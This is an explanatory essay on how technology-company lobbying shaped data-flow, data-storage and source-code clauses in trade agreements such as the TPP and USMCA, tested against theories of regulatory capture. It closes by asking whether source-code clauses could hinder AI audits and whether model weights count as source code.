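# How industry lobbying shaped digital trade rules, and what that predicts for AI governance

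## What are digital trade rules, and what counts as regulatory capture?

Digital trade rules are treaty clauses on electronic commerce. In them, governments promise one another, for example, not to stop data from crossing borders or charge customs duties on downloads. From about 2012, technology companies worked to get the clauses they favoured into trade agreements. Critics call the result regulatory capture, which means that an industry steers public rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Technology companies now also lobby over the rules for artificial intelligence, so it matters whether the critics are right about trade and how anyone could tell.

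### Trade agreements and their digital chapters

A trade agreement is a treaty in which countries promise to treat each other's goods, services and companies in certain ways. Older agreements dealt mostly with tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Newer ones also limit domestic laws that hinder trade.

A trade agreement binds the state rather than the ministers who sign it, so it survives an election. Under international law, a country cannot excuse a breach by citing its own laws, even laws that a new parliament passed for good reasons. Many agreements let another member take a complaint to a panel of arbitrators. If the panel finds a breach and the losing country keeps its law, the other side may raise tariffs on that country's exports. A government can still accept the penalty, renegotiate, or leave, usually after some months' notice. But leaving means giving up the whole agreement, including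 its terms on beef quotas and car tariffs, over one clause about data. By contrast, the next legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by majority vote, so a company that likes the current rules has good reason to care about treaties.

In a 2025 article in Trade, Law and Development, Mira Burri, a professor of international economic law, counted 465 trade agreements signed between January 2000 and November 2024. Of these, 231 contain provisions on digital trade and 135 give it a chapter of its own. Much of a typical chapter covers routine matters, such as accepting electronic signatures and paperless customs forms. Most of the arguments are about five standard clauses.

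| Clause | What governments promise | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | To let companies send data, including personal data, across borders in the course of business | A hotel in Lima can keep its guest bookings with a reservations firm in Vancouver |
| Data storage | Not to make companies use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business | A fitness app from Singapore can sign up users in Chile without renting a server there |
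| Source code | Not to require companies to hand over or open up their source code, the instructions that programmers write | A thermostat maker can sell abroad without giving a ministry the program inside |
| Customs duties on transmissions | Not to charge customs duties on what arrives electronically | A film on disc may face a tariff at the port, but the same film as a download does not |
| Equal treatment of digital products | Not to treat foreign software, video, music or text worse than similar local products | A government cannot put a special tax on Japanese video games and spare its own |

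The clauses have exceptions, and their effect depends heavily on how wide those exceptions are. One example is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific Rim countries agreed in 2017. The United States largely shaped its digital chapter before pulling out. A CPTPP member may restrict data flows or require local storage for a public purpose, but the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised barrier to trade, or restrict more than its purpose requires. As Burri points out, these conditions resemble the general exceptions in World Trade Organization law, which governments have found hard to satisfy. So a country can require private clinics to store patient records domestically, but it may then have to persuade trade arbitrators that nothing milder would have worked. Exceptions to the source code clause differ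 between agreements, and how much they matter for AI depends on their exact wording.

### From lobbying to capture

Capture is one possible outcome of lobbying. A company that asks a negotiator for a clause is lobbying, but it may get nothing, or it may get something that also serves the public. For example, if two customs offices accept the same electronic form, exporters save money and nobody obviously loses. A long list of meetings therefore proves that lobbying took place, but not that it led to capture.

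The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries want four things from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products or help complementary ones, and legally enforced price-fixing. They often prefer entry barriers to cash, because new firms would enter the industry and share the cash, while barriers keep the gains with existing firms.

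One of Stigler's examples was trucking. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the railroads' average haul was longer (trucks competed mainly on short trips), and where the roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads.

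As ProMarket (2021) recounts, Stigler borrowed his explanation of why democracies tolerate regulatory capture from the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers who each have a lot at stake can organise and pay for a campaign, while millions of consumers who each lose a little have no reason to study the matter or fight over it.

Stigler's article is now widely associated with the idea of "regulatory capture", but he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Another essay in ProMarket makes the fair objection that his phrase "as a rule" claims too much. His method is a bigger problem. Stigler held that analysts should infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reject this in their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014).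 They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Stigler described industries that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add the opposite case, "corrosive capture," in which firms get rules weakened or removed against the public interest. This suits digital trade better, because a clause that stops governments from demanding local storage or source code does not shield any firm from competitors. If such a clause is a product of capture at all, it is closer to the corrosive kind.

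### Three faces of power

The railroads in Stigler's account won a visible contest, but industries can also get their way without one. Political theorists distinguish three "faces" of power to describe this.

The most familiar face of power concerns who wins. Robert Dahl studied it in New Haven by looking at who got proposals through over opposition and who vetoed them. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that Dahl had missed the power to set the agenda, which lets a group "keep certain issues out of the public domain". One of their examples was a citizens' commission that never blocked the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was weak, but Bachrach and Baratz wrote that it could equally mean the commission was so strong that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. In a trade negotiation, the equivalent would be a meeting to which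 nobody thought to invite the privacy regulator.

The remaining face of power is the power to define the terms, so that people come to want what suits the powerful. If every official calls local storage laws "digital protectionism", defending such a law sounds like defending protectionism, and few will try. In *Technology, Regulation, and Capture*, the sociologist Wendy Li places digital trade policy in this category.

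Cultural capture, the form of regulatory capture that matches this last face, occurs when officials come to see an industry's interest as the public interest, without bribery or pressure. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) traces it to three ordinary habits. People trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and listen to those they meet socially. The psychological evidence is reasonably solid. In one experiment that Kwak cites, people whom researchers had sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. The evidence about regulators is more anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where an employee of a bank regulator was also present. When a bank executive mistook this employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself,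 the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture decided the outcome, because officials always have several possible reasons for what they believe. In 2003, for example, the main regulator of American national banks proposed to widen preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones. It received more than 2,700 comment letters and, form letters aside, the vast majority opposed the plan. The regulator kept the core of the plan anyway. That looks bad, but one could plausibly argue at the time that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper.

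### The Carpenter and Moss test

To claim capture, on the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose, a researcher has to do three things:

- state what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted intentionally to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

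They apply the same standard to cultural capture. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it.

Researchers most often skip the requirement of intentional action, which neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to meet. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a much-quoted letter of 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, because such bodies come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Historians have treated the letter as proof of capture, but it is an interested party's prediction and doesn't show what the commission actually did. Many scholars also attribute the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcast band to established stations keeping rivals off the air. Moss and Carpenter, in *A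 Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer look at the records turned up essentially no evidence of improper influence, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

Because this standard is so rigorous, real capture may go unproved. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, since people disagree about the public interest, and says that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may under-diagnose capture, but they think over-diagnosis is currently much more common.

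Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse than it should be, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better with no rule, or with a completely new one. Moss and Carpenter put this as simple arithmetic. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Capture is strong when

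*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and weak when the left side stays at or above *η*. Take a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and set *η* at zero. Capture that wastes 15 leaves a net gain of 25, which is weak capture. Capture that wastes 50 leaves a net loss of 10, and the rule should go. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare. For a data flow clause, the corresponding question is whether a country is better off with the clause as it stands than with no clause at all, which is a different question from whether public-spirited negotiators would have written a better one.

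### Lobbying as help to allies

A less sinister explanation for friendly relations between officials and lobbyists is that they already agree. Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who share their views, which is odd if their job is to buy votes or change minds. One study of American farm bills estimated that farm groups won votes by raising their contributions by $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, which are surprisingly small sums for buying votes.

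Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain both puzzles by treating lobbying as a kind of matching grant. A legislator cares about many issues but has too little time and staff for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one and offers research, draft amendments and information about how others will vote. The legislator has to put in some work to use this help, just as the recipient of a matching grant has to contribute funds. The legislator's opinions don't change, but the office spends more effort on the lobbyist's issue and less on others.

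The model makes testable predictions. If it is right, lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest and most productive allies, rarely lobby undecided legislators, and leave opponents alone. Allies will work harder after lobbyists contact them, and legislators will often contact lobbyists first. Public interest groups with no money for campaigns will still gain access if they offer useful expertise. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position mainly when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming, and its result is in doubt.

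The model describes the US Congress, and extending it to trade negotiators takes some guesswork. Like legislators, negotiators have too much to do and too little expertise, so the grant part of the model carries over well. The conditions for persuasion carry over less well, because officials draft treaty text in private and nobody votes on each clause. A negotiator with no firm view on source code might be quite easy to persuade.

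### Telling the two apart

Either explanation would produce many friendly emails and a final text that the industry likes. Telling them apart requires knowing what the officials wanted before the companies lobbied them. If an agency's earlier papers already favour free data flows, and the companies then supply wording and technical detail, the evidence fits Hall and Deardorff's explanation. If the agency had opposed the clause or never considered it, and came to support it after a lobbying campaign with no other event to explain the change, capture becomes more likely.

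Other evidence helps a little. Lobbyists who seek out doubtful officials are probably trying to change their minds. An official's request for help with a draft suggests that the official and the company were already allies, while a company memo on why the agency should want the clause at all suggests that they were not. If the agency turned away opposing groups that offered equally useful expertise, a shortage of staff cannot be the only reason it listened to the company.

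Cultural capture makes this harder, because an official's sincere agreement may be the result of earlier industry effort. But people who choose to work in a trade ministry probably favor open markets before any lobbyist contacts them, just as people who join an environmental agency tend to care about the environment. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to check whether the officials' arguments and vocabulary first appeared in industry documents, and whether colleagues elsewhere in government who had less contact with the industry reached the same view.

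Proof that officials honestly agreed with an industry does not settle whether the public lost out. An industry's help can change a policy without changing anyone's mind, because it leaves one side's allies better supplied. Hall and Deardorff argue that where only rich groups can afford to help, citizens are represented unequally even though no individual legislator has done anything wrong. If companies give such help deliberately and it moves a treaty text against the public interest, they could meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements for capture. The clearest way to distinguish the two explanations is to ask whether the government would have written much the same clause without the industry's effort. Where the records don't show this, "influence" is a safer word than "capture".

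## How did technology companies get their rules into trade agreements?

Most public knowledge of how these clauses came about starts from an ethnography by Wendy Li, the sociologist who places digital trade under the third face of power. She published an article on it in *Socio-Economic Review* in 2023. In a passage reprinted in Slackfeed's *Regulatory capture’s third face of power* (2024), she describes "technology lobbyists driving every step of the process", from the first policy decisions through to enforcement. She argues that officials went along because they came to see the companies' agenda as ordinary trade policy. If she is right, this is cultural capture, and some of the people who did it have explained their methods.

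From 2015 to 2017, Li was a special assistant at USTR, the office that negotiates American trade agreements. She scheduled meetings for its general counsel and got to know the lobbyists who asked for them. When she later began her research, she called those lobbyists, and they were happy to describe their methods, according to David Dayen's profile of the study in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine. She interviewed 33 trade professionals, spent six months on fieldwork in Washington, and obtained emails between officials and lobbyists through freedom of information requests.

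### From copyright to data

Around 2010, film studios, music labels and software companies had more influence over digital trade policy than any other industries. They owned copyrights and wanted websites to be liable when users posted pirated material. USTR mostly took their side and negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) along those lines. Such rules meant that companies like Google and Facebook would have to pay to constantly police what users uploaded.

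Amazon, Facebook and Google led a new lobby group, the Internet Association, and joined older groups that trade negotiators already knew, such as the Coalition of Services Industries. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) quotes a negotiator who told Li that the companies had previously been "allergic to Washington". Many of the lobbyists they used had worked in Congress or in trade agencies. One, a former Commerce Department official, told Li that a typical meeting was over lunch or coffee, with half the conversation about their children and half about work.

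The lobbyists argued that data crossing a border was trade like any other, and that a law keeping data at home therefore worked like a tariff. Inside USTR, this argument moved the subject from the intellectual property negotiators to the services office. The move mattered because intellectual property negotiators look for websites that infringe rights, while services negotiators look for whatever stops American companies from selling abroad. Services negotiators therefore tend to see a privacy law as an obstacle.

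Li's best example of a changed mind is Jonathan McHale, a USTR official. At a Brookings Institution event in 2013, McHale sounded ambivalent about how to treat data, while the industry lobbyists on the panel insisted that any barrier to it was like a tariff. McHale eventually adopted their view, and in 2022 left for a senior job at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Google, Amazon and Meta. This is close to the before-and-after evidence needed to show capture. But also in 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, and several governments responded with plans to keep their citizens' data at home. Those plans gave trade officials new reasons to worry about storage laws, independent of the lobbying.

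The writer Cory Doctorow admires the study but argues in Pluralistic's *How tech does regulatory capture* that its story of platforms displacing studios is too simple. He points out that ACTA covered much more than piracy and failed because millions of people campaigned against it. The two industries also wanted some of the same things, such as bans on breaking the digital locks on e-books and films. Doctorow also objects that Li leaves out mergers. The technology sector could not agree on what to lobby for until mergers reduced hundreds of firms that hated one another to a handful of giants. This is Olson's argument about small groups with large stakes, and it probably explains the timing of the campaign better than the lunches do.

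### An agenda that outlasted the appointees

In July 2016 USTR created a permanent team for digital trade. *Ambassador Froman Announces New Digital Trade Working Group* (USTR, 2016) describes a "Rapid Response" team that would find and fight barriers to digital trade and coordinate the digital parts of several negotiations. All its members were USTR staff, and its leader was Robert Holleyman, a deputy trade representative who had earlier run the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group for software companies. According to Dayen, the group began with a stakeholder meeting at the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby.

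Political appointees leave when a president does, but career staff mostly stay. That became important within months, when Donald Trump was elected. He had campaigned against the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the agreement that contained the new digital chapter, and nobody knew whether his appointees would care about data. Lobbyists concentrated on the career staff and held so many events that Li could have gone to one every week. One lobbyist told her that "the top politicals" had not made the subject a priority, so the career staff had carried it on. The working group was created four months before Trump's election, though, so it cannot have been set up in response.

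The group also asked the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency whose economists study trade for Congress and the president, to expand its research on digital trade over two years. Technology companies supplied much of the data, including estimates of the value of social media and search traffic. Lobbyists testified at the agency's hearings and sat on panels with its analysts. The USITC then raised its estimate of how much digital trade adds to growth, and industry groups took the new figure back to the negotiators.

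Li describes a loop in which companies helped produce the independent research that officials relied on, and that description seems right. It's less clear that the USITC did anything wrong, since hardly anyone except the companies has figures on search traffic. It's more useful to ask how far the resulting numbers depended on assumptions that favoured the industry, which is publicly known in one important case.

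### The $68 billion estimate

Trump's appointees took up the digital agenda in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. The law required the US International Trade Commission (USITC) to estimate the agreement's effects before Congress could vote on it. In April 2019, the commission estimated that the agreement would raise American output by $68.2 billion, or 0.35 percent, and employment by 176,000 jobs (USITC, 2019). It said the most important parts were new rules for the car industry and clauses that made digital trade policy more certain.

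The certainty clauses were hard to value because they changed no existing law. Governments simply promised not to create certain barriers in future. The economists first estimated how much each barrier would cost if a government did create it. They then credited the agreement with a fraction of that cost:

credited saving = *w* × cost of the barrier

Suppose a data restriction would raise trade costs by 10 percent. With the weight *w* at 0.25, the agreement counts as a 2.5 percent cut in trade costs, even though nobody has imposed the restriction. Earlier research, mostly on tariffs, suggested a weight of about 0.5. The USITC used 0.25 for its main estimate, to be cautious, and also ran the model with weights of 0.5 and zero.

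| Effect on the US economy | Main estimate (*w* = 0.25) | No benefit from certainty (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +0.35% (about $68 billion) | −0.12% (about −$23 billion) |
| Employment | +0.12% (176,000 jobs) | −0.04% (almost 54,000 jobs lost) |
| Real wages | +0.27% | −0.06% |

The percentages in the last column appear in the Economic Policy Institute's *Now you see them, now you don’t*, which takes them from the USITC's tables, and Quartz gives the dollar and job figures. USTR's *Report on the U.S. Employment Impact of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2019) acknowledges that all the main results turn negative at a weight of zero. The loss comes largely from the car rules, which make vehicles more expensive. The weight covers promises on services and investment as well as data, so the swing of roughly $91 billion cannot be attributed to the data clauses alone.

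There are good reasons to think 0.25 was too generous in this case. Simon Lester, a trade lawyer, asked in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The ITC's USMCA Report* (2019) whether any of the three governments had been considering data storage laws, and whether the clause would stop them. Canada and Mexico had also already made similar promises in the TPP's successor. CSIS's *The Road to Ratification* notes that the USITC itself acknowledged that counting those promises would probably have lowered the estimated savings. The USITC also left out the USMCA's sunset clause, which surely makes policy less certain because it ends the agreement after 16 years unless all three countries renew it. Still, Lester and the trade economist Chad Bown told Quartz that the assumptions were reasonable for an unusually difficult task.

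The method also counts data restrictions only as a cost and leaves out any protection they might give patients or consumers. The estimate therefore cannot show that the clauses served the public interest, even if every number in it is right.

Few readers saw the negative results, which first appear on page 56 of a 375-page report and which most press coverage left out. The headline finding spread more widely. *USITC Report Finds Promising Impact from Digital Trade Chapter*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog that McHale's future employer runs, presented the report as showing that the digital chapter would benefit the American economy.

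### Advisers, former colleagues and emails

Companies also have a formal route into trade policy through committees of outside advisers, which American law provides for. The advisers get security clearances and can read and comment on negotiating texts that the public cannot see. They can read the texts on a website, while members of Congress have to visit a secure room. Rethink Trade, a campaign group that wants the system changed, reviewed all 479 advisers on the 27 committees in the early 2020s. It classified 401 of them, or 84 percent, as representing business, according to results published by Common Dreams. Of the 16 advisers from the technology sector, 14 represented corporate interests, and none came from a consumer group, a civil rights group or a union. USTR had by then given one of the committees a non-corporate majority.

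These figures show who advised on trade agreements, but they explain less about digital trade than critics suggest. Technology accounts for about 3 percent of the advisers, while agriculture and food account for 40 percent of the advisers but only about 5 percent of the economy. American trade agreements are not mainly about agriculture, so committee seats alone do not decide policy. The lack of any consumer representative among the technology advisers matters more, because it means that nobody with clearance had the job of objecting.

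Staff have moved in both directions between USTR and the industry. Holleyman came to USTR from the software lobby. McHale left for a lobby group, as did Christine Bliss, a career USTR official who became president of the Coalition of Services Industries. Google's head of government affairs, Karan Bhatia, was a deputy trade representative from 2005 to 2007, and Amazon hired Michael Punke, a former deputy trade representative and ambassador to the World Trade Organization.

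*Big Tech's Big Con* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, illustrates such connections with emails from 2021 and 2022, 128 pages in all, that the campaign group Demand Progress obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The American Prospect (2023) notes that the emails mostly record contacts between lobbyists and USTR's career staff or deputies. Some exchanges were casual, such as when an Amazon lobbyist who had worked at USTR arranged to meet officials at a bar near the office. Punke was invited to talk to Katherine Tai, the new trade representative, "in your personal capacity" about how to approach the job. Two weeks later, USTR staff were asking Amazon which Mexican customs issues he would raise at the meeting.

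In August 2021 Bhatia warned Tai about a Korean bill that would stop Google and Apple from forcing app developers to use their payment systems. Tai replied the next day and promised to "touch base with my counterpart(s) in Seoul". The Korean legislature passed the bill anyway. In early 2022, staff of a deputy trade representative asked Amazon and Google lobbyists for private meetings about the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a planned agreement with 13 other countries. The requests came more than two months before the public learned what the framework would cover. The invitation to Google proposed an "off-the-record" talk with "experts like yourself". Most outside experts could only send written comments.

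Officials often made contact first, which Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying as help to allies predicts and which fits badly with a picture of lobbyists wearing down reluctant officials. But an office that only lacked expertise could also have asked consumer groups and academics, and these emails show officials seeking out their former colleagues. Demand Progress requested correspondence with technology companies, so the emails don't show how often USTR wrote to unions. A senator who was campaigning against the industry then chose the extracts. The emails also date from after the United States had signed its main digital agreements, so they can't show how those agreements were written. Tai seems friendly to Google in the emails, but she withdrew American support for the central clauses at the World Trade Organization in October 2023.

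### How the text spread

The treaty texts are better evidence of what the industry got. Twelve countries signed the TPP in February 2016, and its electronic commerce chapter had binding clauses on data flows, data storage and source code. Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, but the other eleven countries kept the chapter in their own version, the CPTPP, and American negotiators used it as the basis for the USMCA. Li obtained redacted emails from this stage, in which negotiators and lobbyists for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon exchanged suggested wording. Of the documents she found, these come closest to showing companies working on a treaty text.

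Two differences between the TPP and the USMCA favoured the platforms. The USMCA's clause on data storage drops the TPP's exception for measures with a public purpose, so governments must rely on the narrower general exceptions elsewhere in the treaty. The USMCA also added a promise not to treat platforms as if they had created what their users post. That promise does not extend to copyright, and the agreement obliged Canada to lengthen its copyright term, which supports Doctorow's point that the studios had not really lost. The United States and Japan put similar digital terms into a separate agreement in October 2019. Congress never voted on it, because the president concluded it as an executive agreement.

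Counts of how far the clauses spread vary because they measure different things. Dayen counts eighteen countries that had adopted digital provisions "of this type". Burri counts 231 agreements, but includes any with a provision on digital trade, even routine ones that few people would call a victory for Google. *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade* (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024) gives a better sign of American influence. It reports that more than half of all the new digital provisions introduced between 2000 and 2019 appeared in agreements that the United States had signed.

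After 2019 the United States largely stopped negotiating such agreements, but their number kept growing. Jones and her co-authors compared twelve agreements from 2018 to early 2023, provision by provision, across 34 issues. Three were American-led and nine came later. Singapore was the main source of new ideas in the later ones, starting with the digital economy agreement it concluded with Chile and New Zealand in June 2020. It then concluded agreements with Australia, Britain and Korea. Singapore's agreements cover 14 issues that the American ones do not, including digital identities, electronic invoices and the governance of AI, and they mostly treat these new topics as matters for cooperation instead of binding promises.

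Singapore wanted to become a digital hub, to write rules for technology that existing rules didn't cover, and to keep data moving while the United States, the European Union and China took different approaches. Lobbying in Washington doesn't explain these aims. But the Singapore-led agreements kept the core of the American texts. Singapore might well have asked for free data flows without any prompting, but it didn't have to draft the clause from scratch, because it could copy one that American companies had helped to shape.

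### Was it capture?

Defenders of the clauses reply that the United States wanted open data flows anyway. AEI, a free-market think tank, says that American support for them goes back "at least to the Obama administration", but this doesn't contradict Li, who dates the change to those same years. Older evidence is harder to reconcile with her claim that officials at the start of the Obama administration "initially had no agenda for grappling with data and digital trade". Jones and colleagues trace an American "Digital Agenda" in trade agreements to the early 2000s, and the agreement the United States signed with South Korea in 2007 already said that both governments would try to avoid unnecessary barriers to electronic information flows.

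The claim of "no agenda" is therefore too strong. However, the Korean clause was only a promise to try, and it did not cover local storage or source code. The companies seem to have helped turn a mild existing preference into something firmer and much wider. Building on an existing preference is consistent with Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, but expanding it this far looks more like persuasion.

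The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) describes Congress as "heavily involved" in setting American priorities for the agreement. In a 2015 law, Congress told negotiators to seek rules against restrictions on data flows and against local storage requirements. In the winter of 2019–20, the USMCA passed the House by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. This record shows that USTR did not hide the clauses from elected politicians, but it is weaker evidence that the politicians wanted them. The 2015 law passed the House by only ten votes. The USMCA's larger majorities were for a package that also dealt with cars, dairy and Mexican labour rights, which Congress had to accept or reject whole. The companies also lobbied Congress, so they may have influenced its approval.

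The 2015 law also provides a rough benchmark for judging the agreements. Under it, legitimate policy aims could justify rules that affect data flows, as long as the rules were transparent, non-discriminatory and no more restrictive than necessary. The TPP's exceptions follow that formula fairly closely, but the USMCA goes further by removing the exception from its ban on local storage requirements. To judge whether industry captured the process, it is more useful to ask who wanted that exception removed, and why, than to argue about free data flows in general. Congress approved the USMCA but did not vote separately on removing the exception.

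Negotiators and business groups also saw real protectionism abroad. In the mid-2010s USTR reported "a growing trend" of laws that forced companies to keep data or equipment in the country, citing China, Russia, Vietnam and Indonesia, according to the Disruptive Competition Project. Such laws can favour local firms and keep data within reach of the security services, so an official acting in the public interest might oppose them too. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, still defends the USMCA's digital rules as an alternative to the Chinese model. But of the four countries USTR cited, only Vietnam signed the TPP, and none is a party to the USMCA or the agreement with Japan, so the clauses mostly bind countries that were not the problem. Defenders can say the rules were meant to set a precedent, and Singapore's agreements suggest they partly did.

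Another defence is that USTR's job is to help American exporters. Burcu Kilic, a critic of the digital agenda, notes that the office has long served other powerful industries in the same way, including agriculture and pharmaceuticals. It would have been odd for it to ignore the country's most successful companies. That makes the companies' success less surprising, but it doesn't show whether the public gained.

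Li's evidence is strongest on the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that requires deliberate industry action, because the lobbyists told her what they were trying to do. She also has good evidence that it had some effect. She told Dayen that in "so many emails and public remarks" lobbyists introduced talking points that officials then repeated, as one would expect if the ideas came from the industry. Her argument is weaker on the public interest. Li's abstract, in *Technology, Regulation, and Capture*, says that capture works through "the construction and manipulation of 'public interests'". That may be true, but it leaves her without an independent standard for saying that the public lost. The USITC's estimate can't supply one either, for the reasons above. This evidence clearly shows that the industry influenced the clauses, but it doesn't prove that the industry captured the policy.

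Some of the uncertainty comes from the method. An ethnography is a good way to learn how people in a policy field talk, whom they trust and what they no longer question, and counting meetings would not have shown how the subject moved from one office to another. But lobbyists have a professional interest in sounding effective, and readers cannot check anonymous interviews. Li's old job gave her access that other researchers lack, and it probably also shaped whom she thought to call. The main limitation is that she studied one campaign, which succeeded. The copyright industries also had trade associations and a sympathetic USTR, and ACTA still failed, so access does not guarantee a result. To find out how much difference it makes, researchers would have to compare Washington with trade ministries where the same companies tried the same approach and failed.

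## Have source code clauses limited AI regulation?

The source code clause is the digital trade rule most likely to get in the way of AI regulation, because inspectors may need to read a program's code to learn how it reaches its decisions. Negotiators included the clause in the TPP, agreed in 2015, because some governments were making foreign companies hand over code as a condition of entering their markets, and the companies feared that it would end up with local competitors. USTR said that no earlier American trade agreement had forbidden such demands, according to Covington's *TPP Holds Major Potential for Digital Services and Commerce* (2015). AI audits became a priority only years later, after governments had put similar clauses into several other agreements.

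Critics such as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives now warn that the clause could impede rules for AI and for social media algorithms. Supporters, including ITIF in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), value it as protection against forced disclosure. The clause can do both, to degrees that depend on its wording.

### What three of the clauses forbid

| | TPP, Article 14.17 (kept in the CPTPP) | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU-UK agreement, Article 207 |
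|---|---|---|---|
| What a government may not require | Transfer of, or access to, source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software | The same, and the same for any algorithm expressed in the code | Transfer of, or access to, source code, whether or not as a condition of sale |
| Whose software the clause protects | Software that a person or company from another member country owns | The same | Software that a person or company from the other side owns |
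| Which software | Mass-market software, except where critical infrastructure uses it | All | All |
| Exceptions for regulators and courts | They may order changes to the code, and patent rules still apply, but there is no general right of access | They may demand code for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Courts and competition authorities may demand code, and so may regulators that enforce laws on the public safety of users online |
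| Public purchasing | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt for voluntary transfers, such as under a procurement contract |

All three clauses bar governments from requiring "access" to source code as well as its "transfer". The ban therefore applies even if an inspector reads the code on the company's premises and takes nothing away.

The TPP version covers the least software but gives regulators the least room. In Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*, a copy of the chapter on a Chinese government website, the exceptions let a government order a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but they don't mention inspecting the code first. The USMCA text, in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), drops the TPP's limit to mass-market software and adds algorithms, which it defines broadly enough ("a defined sequence of steps" to solve a problem) to include procedures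 that aren't software. In exchange, regulators get an explicit exception. The EU-UK version, reprinted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, doesn't mention algorithms, but its ban also covers demands unrelated to putting a product on the market.

None of the three stops a government from inspecting its own companies' code. They also don't cover companies from countries outside the agreement. The United States never joined the CPTPP, for example, so an American company has no claim under it in its own name. A company normally can't enforce the clause itself and has to persuade its government to bring a case.

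In addition to these specific exceptions, all three agreements apply general exceptions to the clause. The text in the World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016) shows that the TPP takes its general exceptions from the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. These exceptions allow measures that are necessary to protect public morals, public order, life or health, or to enforce other laws that comply with the agreement. As with the exceptions for data rules, the government has to show that no less restrictive measure would have worked.

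### Are model weights source code?

A modern AI model consists of code that programmers write and weights that training produces. The weights, often billions of numbers, determine what the model does with a given input, so someone who read only the code would learn fairly little about why the model turned down one loan application and accepted another. None of the three clauses mentions weights or defines source code.

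When a treaty leaves a term undefined, arbitrators look for its ordinary meaning in context. That may not help much with "source code", according to Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, an Oxford University policy brief. Computer scientists told them that the field has no settled definition of the term, and that people often call machine learning models "code" too, since a computer can execute them. Under this broader usage, the clause could cover model weights, and perhaps even training data.

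The narrower reading, that "source code" excludes model weights, is probably better. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a brief for Southeast Asian trade negotiators, defines source code as the "human-readable instructions" that programmers write. Programmers don't write a model's weights and can't read them the way they read code. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that draft rules for enforcing the EU's AI Act also list source code and model weights separately. But those rules are a 2026 draft from only one side, so they can't settle what negotiators meant years earlier.

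The USMCA is a harder case because it refers to algorithms. A company could argue that the "sequence of steps" in its model is incomplete without the weights, since most of the steps multiply something by them. But the clause protects an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and weights are usually stored in a separate file. Trade practitioners seem to consider the question open. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the changes that could result from the agreement's review.

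Jones and colleagues also worry that application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another, could count as source code. A government then could not require even the simplest outside tests. Treating APIs as source code seems a stretch, at least for testing, because a tester who sends questions to a model through an API sees only the answers and none of the code behind them.

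### A law requiring audits before sale

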